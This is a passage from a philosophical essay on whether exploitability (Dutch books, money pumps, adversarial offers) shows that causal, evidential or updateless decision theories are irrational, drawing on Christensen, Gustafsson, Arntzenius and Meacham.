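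However, he can keep taking money from her now and then. The hypothesis "take the risky option and get 1" keeps predicting a higher payoff than she expects, so she must go on testing it forever, and each test costs her ½. If she tests it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, she will have run 1,000 tests in the first million rounds and lost 500. Her average loss per round is then 0.0005 and shrinking, but her total loss grows without limit. A test of long-run average loss also doesn't limit how badly she does in her first thousand or million rounds, so it is no help with a problem she will face only once.

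EDT's payment in XOR Blackmail also passes the test. Suppose a landlord with thousands of houses receives a long series of letters from a perfectly accurate blackmailer. Whenever she refuses to pay, the house has termites and she loses $1,000,000, but when she pays, the house is sound and she loses only $1,000. If she learns in the way Oesterheld and colleagues describe, she will pay nearly every time. They require only that she learn to get the highest reward in the current problem, whatever the effect on later ones. She gets letters about sound houses because she is willing to pay, but the test doesn't penalize this.

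### Exploitability in game theory

Game theorists have a measure called "exploitability" that avoids some of these difficulties. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game for each player is the best average result that player can guarantee. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that value when the opponent knows the strategy and replies as well as possible. The opponent may know that the strategy involves tossing a coin, but not how the coin will land.

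In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, the value of the game is zero. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because nobody can profit from knowing this. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of $1 a round. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always play paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. Her exploitability is 25 cents a round.

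We can treat Adversarial Offer as a game of this kind if the seller must put $3 in at least one of the two boxes. A buyer who tosses a coin to choose a box makes at least 50 cents on average, and the seller can keep him from averaging more by filling one box at random, so the value of the game to him is 50 cents. If the seller can predict which box he will buy, she can leave it empty, and he loses $1, which is $1.50 below the value. Someone who never buys loses no money but is still exploitable by 50 cents, so by this standard refusing is also a fault, though a third as large as CDT's.

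This measure works well in game theory because the rules of the game fix the payoffs and no opponent can foresee a random choice. So in any finite game of this kind, a player has some strategy with an exploitability of zero. An exploiter of decision theories, however, can invent a new game for each theory. The original Adversarial Offer also rules out random choices, and Skalse's designer can leave a box empty if the theory merely permits taking it at random.

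Two of the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe don't have to play this guardedly against each other. They can settle into any pattern of play that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself, including cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether a smaller loss is a smaller fault

To avoid choosing an exploiter arbitrarily, a critic could follow Schervish and colleagues and give each theory the highest rate of loss that any exploiter could cause. If he measures the loss as a share of the money handed over, the rate is 100% for CDT, EDT and UDT alike. A seller of boxes who predicts perfectly leaves a follower of CDT with an empty box every time, a blackmailer gives a follower of EDT nothing for her money, and a lying mugger gives a follower of UDT nothing for hers. To separate the theories, the critic has to exclude some exploiters, and the result depends on which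 ones he excludes. If he excludes liars, UDT loses nothing to the mugger. If he also excludes anyone who responds to what people would do in situations that may never arise, EDT loses nothing to the blackmailer, but CDT still loses to the seller of boxes.

The highest rate also doesn't show how many ways there are to exploit someone. Suppose the woman with 60% beliefs about rain and dry weather makes the same mistake about tomorrow's football match. An exploiter can now take another 20 cents from her by making another $2 worth of bets, so her rate, the loss divided by the total face value, is still 10%. Similarly, a theory that loses a quarter of its followers' money in one peculiar problem would have the same rate as a theory that loses a quarter in each of a thousand ordinary problems.

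Some people will think the amounts don't matter, because a theory of rational choice is either correct or not, and advice to make a losing purchase is mistaken however small the loss. The calculations for Adversarial Offer give this view some support. A follower of CDT reasons in the same way whether the seller is right 51% of the time or 99% of the time. His loss is nearly fifty times larger in the second case only because she is a better predictor. The size of the loss is therefore mainly a measure of the seller's skill, and a defender of CDT can't use a small loss to show that the reasoning behind it was nearly right.

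The amounts matter more to someone who has to choose a rule and follow it. If every rule can lose money, she can reasonably prefer one that loses two cents on the dollar in a rare kind of deal to one that sometimes loses thousands of dollars. Her choice would depend on which exploiters she expects to meet, so it would show only which rule suits her circumstances.

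## Whether a loss shows irrationality

The repairs to the exploitability argument change which losses count against a theory and how heavily, but none supports the argument's third premise, that a rational agent would not end up worse off in this way. A follower of CDT can admit that he loses an average of 25 cents in Adversarial Offer and still ask why that makes him irrational. Even for ordinary Dutch books, it is hard to show that a guaranteed loss makes someone irrational. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, says he knows of no satisfactory statement of the Dutch book argument.

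### Loss as a fault and loss as a symptom

On the pragmatic reading, losing money is itself the fault. That reading works badly for degrees of belief. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, observes that no bookie knows his degrees of belief and can force him to bet on them. Even if there were such a bookie, the losses would show only that his beliefs had bad financial consequences, not that they were defective as beliefs. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, agrees that an argument about money is the wrong kind of argument for a rule about belief.

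This objection is weaker when the target is a decision theory, because a theory that advises people what to do can have practical defects. But a pragmatic critic then has to compare the theories' overall results, which depend on the exploiters people meet.

On the inconsistency reading, the loss reveals a fault the bettor would have even if she never met a bookie. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested the argument in the 1920s, mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports much debate about what he meant to show. But he wrote that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability has inconsistent preferences between options. Brian Skyrms later described the fault as a failure to value a betting arrangement the same way however it is described. Someone who buys the two 51-cent tickets, on a statement and on its negation, is certain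 to receive a dollar. She values that dollar at $1.02 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a dollar, and the bookie collects the difference.

Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom, but he thinks the fault lies in the agent's beliefs, not her preferences. It could lie in her preferences only if having a degree of belief consisted in being willing to bet at certain odds. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of a man who is confident that his partner loves him. He would probably bet on it, but he also feels joy and expects them to be together in five years. None of these is more essential to his confidence than the others, and any of them might be missing. Christensen also imagines people who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought rain was more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with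 her beliefs, even though she had no preferences that could be inconsistent. He proposes that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain odds as fair, other things being equal. If someone's beliefs sanction a set of bets that is certain to lose, the beliefs are defective. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

The inconsistency reading runs into trouble when the bets come at different times, because people can change their minds without contradicting themselves. In Christensen's example, a diner thinks it 50% likely that his colleagues have chosen a Thai restaurant, and 90% likely that he will enjoy dinner if they have. But if he learns that they have chosen it, he will think enjoyment only 80% likely. A bookie who knows this can offer him three bets, each of which seems fair to him when he accepts it:

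| | Thai restaurant, enjoys dinner | Thai restaurant, doesn't enjoy it | Other restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: he will enjoy dinner if it is Thai | +$10 | −$90 | Off |
| Now: it will be the Thai restaurant | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| After he learns it is Thai: he won't enjoy dinner | −$20 | +$80 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Brad Armendt locates the fault at the start, when the diner is already committed to a rule for revising his beliefs that doesn't fit those beliefs. Christensen adds that the bookie can offer the third bet at the outset, on condition that they go to the Thai restaurant, so that the diner accepts a losing set of bets all at once. This works only if the diner thinks his rule is reasonable. Someone who knows that he gets too optimistic whenever a friend tries to quit smoking has a bad habit, but he needn't bet according to it in advance.

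### The buyer's two prices

To apply the inconsistency reading to CDT, we ask whether someone who follows it values the same thing in two ways. Suppose the buyer in Adversarial Offer is sure that he will buy a box and that the seller expected him to buy one, and he thinks he is equally likely to buy either. He thinks each box is 50% likely to hold $3, so he values each at $1.50. Once he has paid for the first box, he values it at only $0.75, as the seller does.

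The buyer's defender can say that the buyer has learned something. He knew all along that the first box was 25% likely to be full if he bought it. Once he has bought it, he believes exactly that, so he revises his beliefs as the diner should have done. His estimates also don't drift in a predictable direction. His probability that the first box is full falls to 25% if he buys it and rises to 75% if he buys the other, which averages out to the 50% he started with. A bookie who bet with him only on whether the first box is full couldn't guarantee himself a profit.

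The critic can reply that the fault is in how the buyer values his options, not in his beliefs. Suppose that before he chooses, a friend offers him a bet that takes effect only if he buys the first box. He would then also pay the friend $1 and receive $3 if the box is full. He refuses because the box is probably empty if he buys it. He then buys the first box from the seller on the same terms. He has learned nothing about the boxes in between, so by Skyrms's standard he seems to have valued one arrangement in two ways.

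A follower of CDT will deny that the arrangements are the same. In the friend's bet, buying the box is a circumstance he may turn out to be in, whereas at the seller's table he is deciding whether to buy it, and according to CDT he shouldn't treat a choice he is making as evidence about its own merits. This reply is consistent, so the inconsistency reading refutes CDT only with the further assumption that agents should price an option as they would price a bet on its result. Followers of EDT accept that assumption. A defender of CDT who rejects it, but who objects to paying $1.02 for two tickets that together pay $1, needs to explain why the description matters for the box but not for the tickets.

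### The homeowner before and after the letter

The homeowner in XOR Blackmail also changes her mind if she follows EDT. Before any letter arrives, she would pay to make herself unable to give in to one, but once she has a letter, she wants to give in.

In her case there clearly is new evidence, because the letter rules out two of the four possibilities she started with. Her defender can add that she hasn't changed her view of what to do if a letter comes, since she already thought that paying after getting one would be better news than refusing. She preferred a policy of refusing because she was also counting the cases where a refuser's house is sound and no letter comes.

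But people who expect new evidence don't usually want to limit how they can respond to it. Someone waiting for a medical test result would not normally pay to be unable to act on it. The homeowner would, because she already knows how the letter will affect her and thinks that acting on it is a mistake. The critic can therefore say that she puts two values on the same thing, handing over $1,000 when the letter comes, and that the letter only determines which of them she uses. Her defender, unlike the buyer's, can point to an event, but the event doesn't explain why she distrusts her own response to it.

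Followers of UDT do not change their minds in this way. Before the toss they think giving Omega $100 on tails is a good policy, and they still act on it afterwards, so on the inconsistency reading their loss does not show irrationality. Consistency alone does little to recommend a theory, however, since a person who refuses every offer on principle is also consistent.

### Losses that no theory could avoid

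It seems unfair to blame someone for a loss she could not have avoided. If a chess player takes over a lost position and loses, that doesn't make her a bad player. So one might hold that if no available theory could have avoided a loss, the loss cannot count against anyone.

This principle is ambiguous. If we apply it to one problem at a time, it excuses nobody, because in any one diagonal problem followers of some other theory avoid the loss. If we apply it to kinds of loss, it excuses being outperformed, because no theory avoids that in every problem. But it doesn't excuse voluntary losses in the same way, because someone who refuses every offer never suffers one. We can exclude her only by saying that her rule isn't a serious theory. Critics and defenders would then have to agree on which theories are serious, which is close to what they were arguing about.

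The principle also doesn't excuse every loss of a kind nobody can avoid, because the size of the loss can still matter. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case in which God lets you live for any finite time you name. Whatever you say, you could have named a longer time, so everyone does worse than they could have done. But someone who asks for two years still chooses better than someone who asks for one.

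### Infinite series of good choices

Arntzenius and colleagues use infinite cases to argue that disaster need not be a sign of irrationality. In Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed period. She may eat any finite number, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) values the first piece at ½ to her, the second at ¼ and so on, and leaving Eden at −10.

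If Eve is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will have to leave whether or not she takes the first. If she is going to take only finitely many, adding the first won't make her leave. Either way she gains ½ by taking it, as long as this choice doesn't affect her later ones. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

Another of their cases is an infinite Dutch book. A man tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers a series of bets on when this will happen:

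| Bet | Wins | Loses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

The series continues in the same way, and every bet is favourable on average. But whichever toss first lands tails, the win on one bet is $1 less than the loss on the next, so anyone who accepts all the bets is certain to lose $1.

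Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch books show nothing about rationality when there are infinitely many bets. They agree with Christensen that the problem with an ordinary Dutch book is a conflict between judging each bet good and judging the whole set bad. Those judgments conflict only if approving of each bet commits a person to approving of them all, and Satan's Apple is a counterexample to that principle for infinite sets. If Eve can choose all her pieces at once, she should compare whole selections, and any finite selection is better than the whole apple. If she has to choose piece by piece and can't bind herself to a plan, they hold that she rationally ought to take every piece. They attribute her loss to her inability to bind herself, which they don't count as irrational.

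Gustafsson has to resist this, because he argues that exploitability is a sign of irrational preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves such puzzles, money-pump arguments are invalid. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers an exploiter who offers an agent a little more money with each trade, but takes it all back and charges her a fee if she never stops trading. If reason required her to accept every trade, she would foresee at the first trade that accepting leads to the fee and declining leaves her with what she has. Reason would then require her to decline, so it cannot require her to accept every trade.

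Wherever she stops, she forgoes money, since one more trade would have brought her more. Gustafsson accepts this, but he distinguishes forgoing a sure gain from paying for something one could have kept for free. He holds that only the second is a sign of irrationality. If forgoing gains were also a sign, money-pump arguments would count against perfectly sensible preferences, because agents who have them can't avoid forgoing gains in this case.

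His proof works because declining a trade ends the series. Eve can't end hers by declining a piece, because Satan offers her the second whether or not she takes the first. If she foresees that she will take all the others, she knows she will have to leave Eden even if she refuses the first, so foresight gives her no reason to refuse it. She seems to have sensible preferences and full foresight, and she still has to leave Eden.

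### Whether binding excuses a loss

Arntzenius and colleagues excuse Eve on grounds that Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle, and he shows how much accepting it would change.

Arntzenius and colleagues write as causal decision theorists, but their principle helps EDT more than CDT. Mary, who bets on the Red Sox, would bind herself to betting on the Yankees before she heard any announcement, so the principle excuses her losses. The same goes for followers of EDT who see into both of Newcomb's boxes. But if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, a follower of CDT can't influence it by binding herself, so she still gets only $1,000. In Adversarial Offer, as under policy-CDT, a buyer who could bind himself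 would save Monday's 20 cents but still buy a box, so the principle excuses only the loss of the 20 cents.

The principle also excuses people whom nearly everyone would criticize. The academic who pays the dean to keep her own job could have kept it for free if she had bound herself to refuse all his offers. Gustafsson answers a similar defence of her. He agrees that paying is sensible, given her preferences, because she can't count on herself to refuse the later offers. But she can't count on herself because her preferences are cyclic, and he is criticizing those preferences, not the payment.

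A critic of CDT can make the same point about Monday's 20 cents, but not easily about Eve, who just likes apples and likes Eden more.

### Three responses and their costs

Since every theory can be made to do worse than some rival, philosophers can say that these losses are not faults, that every theory is at fault, or that only some of the losses are faults.

People who say that every theory is at fault can keep the third premise, but they give up using it to choose between theories. They also have to accept that any advice, even to an ideally clever agent, involves some irrationality. The case of choosing a lifespan suggests that they could still rank theories as more or less faulty, but they would need an agreed measure of the losses.

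If a loss doesn't show irrationality, the exploitability argument counts against no theory. One version of this view is that problems with predictors lie outside a decision theory's proper scope, so using them against CDT is like judging a car by how it runs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this comparison and think few decision theorists will like it, because Adversarial Offer resembles Newcomb's problem, the case that is supposed to show CDT's strength.

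The larger problem with denying that a loss shows irrationality, which Oesterheld and Conitzer also raise, is that it weakens the case for expected utility theory, because Dutch books and money pumps are among the best-known arguments for it. A defender of CDT might reply that he has other reasons for accepting expected utility theory, and he does have some for the part that concerns probabilities. Joyce, who is also one of CDT's main defenders, argues without appealing to betting losses that degrees of belief that break the probability axioms are less accurate than they could be, whatever turns out to be true.

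The money pumps are harder to replace. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms, including transitivity and independence, chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, but these theorems give no reason to accept the axioms. Someone who gives up money pumps has to defend these two axioms by intuition, and many people don't find independence intuitive. The cautious agent who squares the probabilities of better outcomes, and so sometimes avoids the Frustrater's boxes, violates independence. A defender of CDT who drops the exploitability test therefore escapes his critics' main argument against him but loses one of his main arguments against her.

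He could give up less by following Arntzenius and colleagues, who deny only that infinite Dutch books have any force. He could then still use the two 51-cent tickets to criticize incoherent beliefs. But Adversarial Offer involves one choice among three options, so their point doesn't excuse the buyer. He could add the Binding Principle, but that wouldn't excuse the buyer either, and he would have to give up Gustafsson's argument against the academic.

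The remaining response, that only some losses are faults, needs a reason for drawing the line in a particular place. Gustafsson's distinction between paying and forgoing a gain is a natural candidate. It excuses the follower of FDT who leaves $3 in the sealed box, and it counts against the buyer who pays for a box that is probably empty. But whether someone has paid or merely forgone a gain can depend on when we start counting their money. Suppose the seller of the sealed box gives everyone $2 beforehand and then makes every option, including declining, $2 more expensive. Everyone ends up with the same amount as in the original case. But a follower of FDT, who declines, now pays $2, although buying the full box would have cost her nothing overall.

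She still differs from the buyer in Adversarial Offer, who could have walked away for free whatever his theory advised. Buying the sealed box would have cost her nothing only because FDT advises against it. If FDT had advised her to buy, the box would have been empty, and she would have lost $3 of her own and the seller's money. So we can still draw the line after changing the starting point if we ask whether the agent had an option whose result did not depend on what her theory recommended, and whether she foreseeably did worse than that option would have left her.
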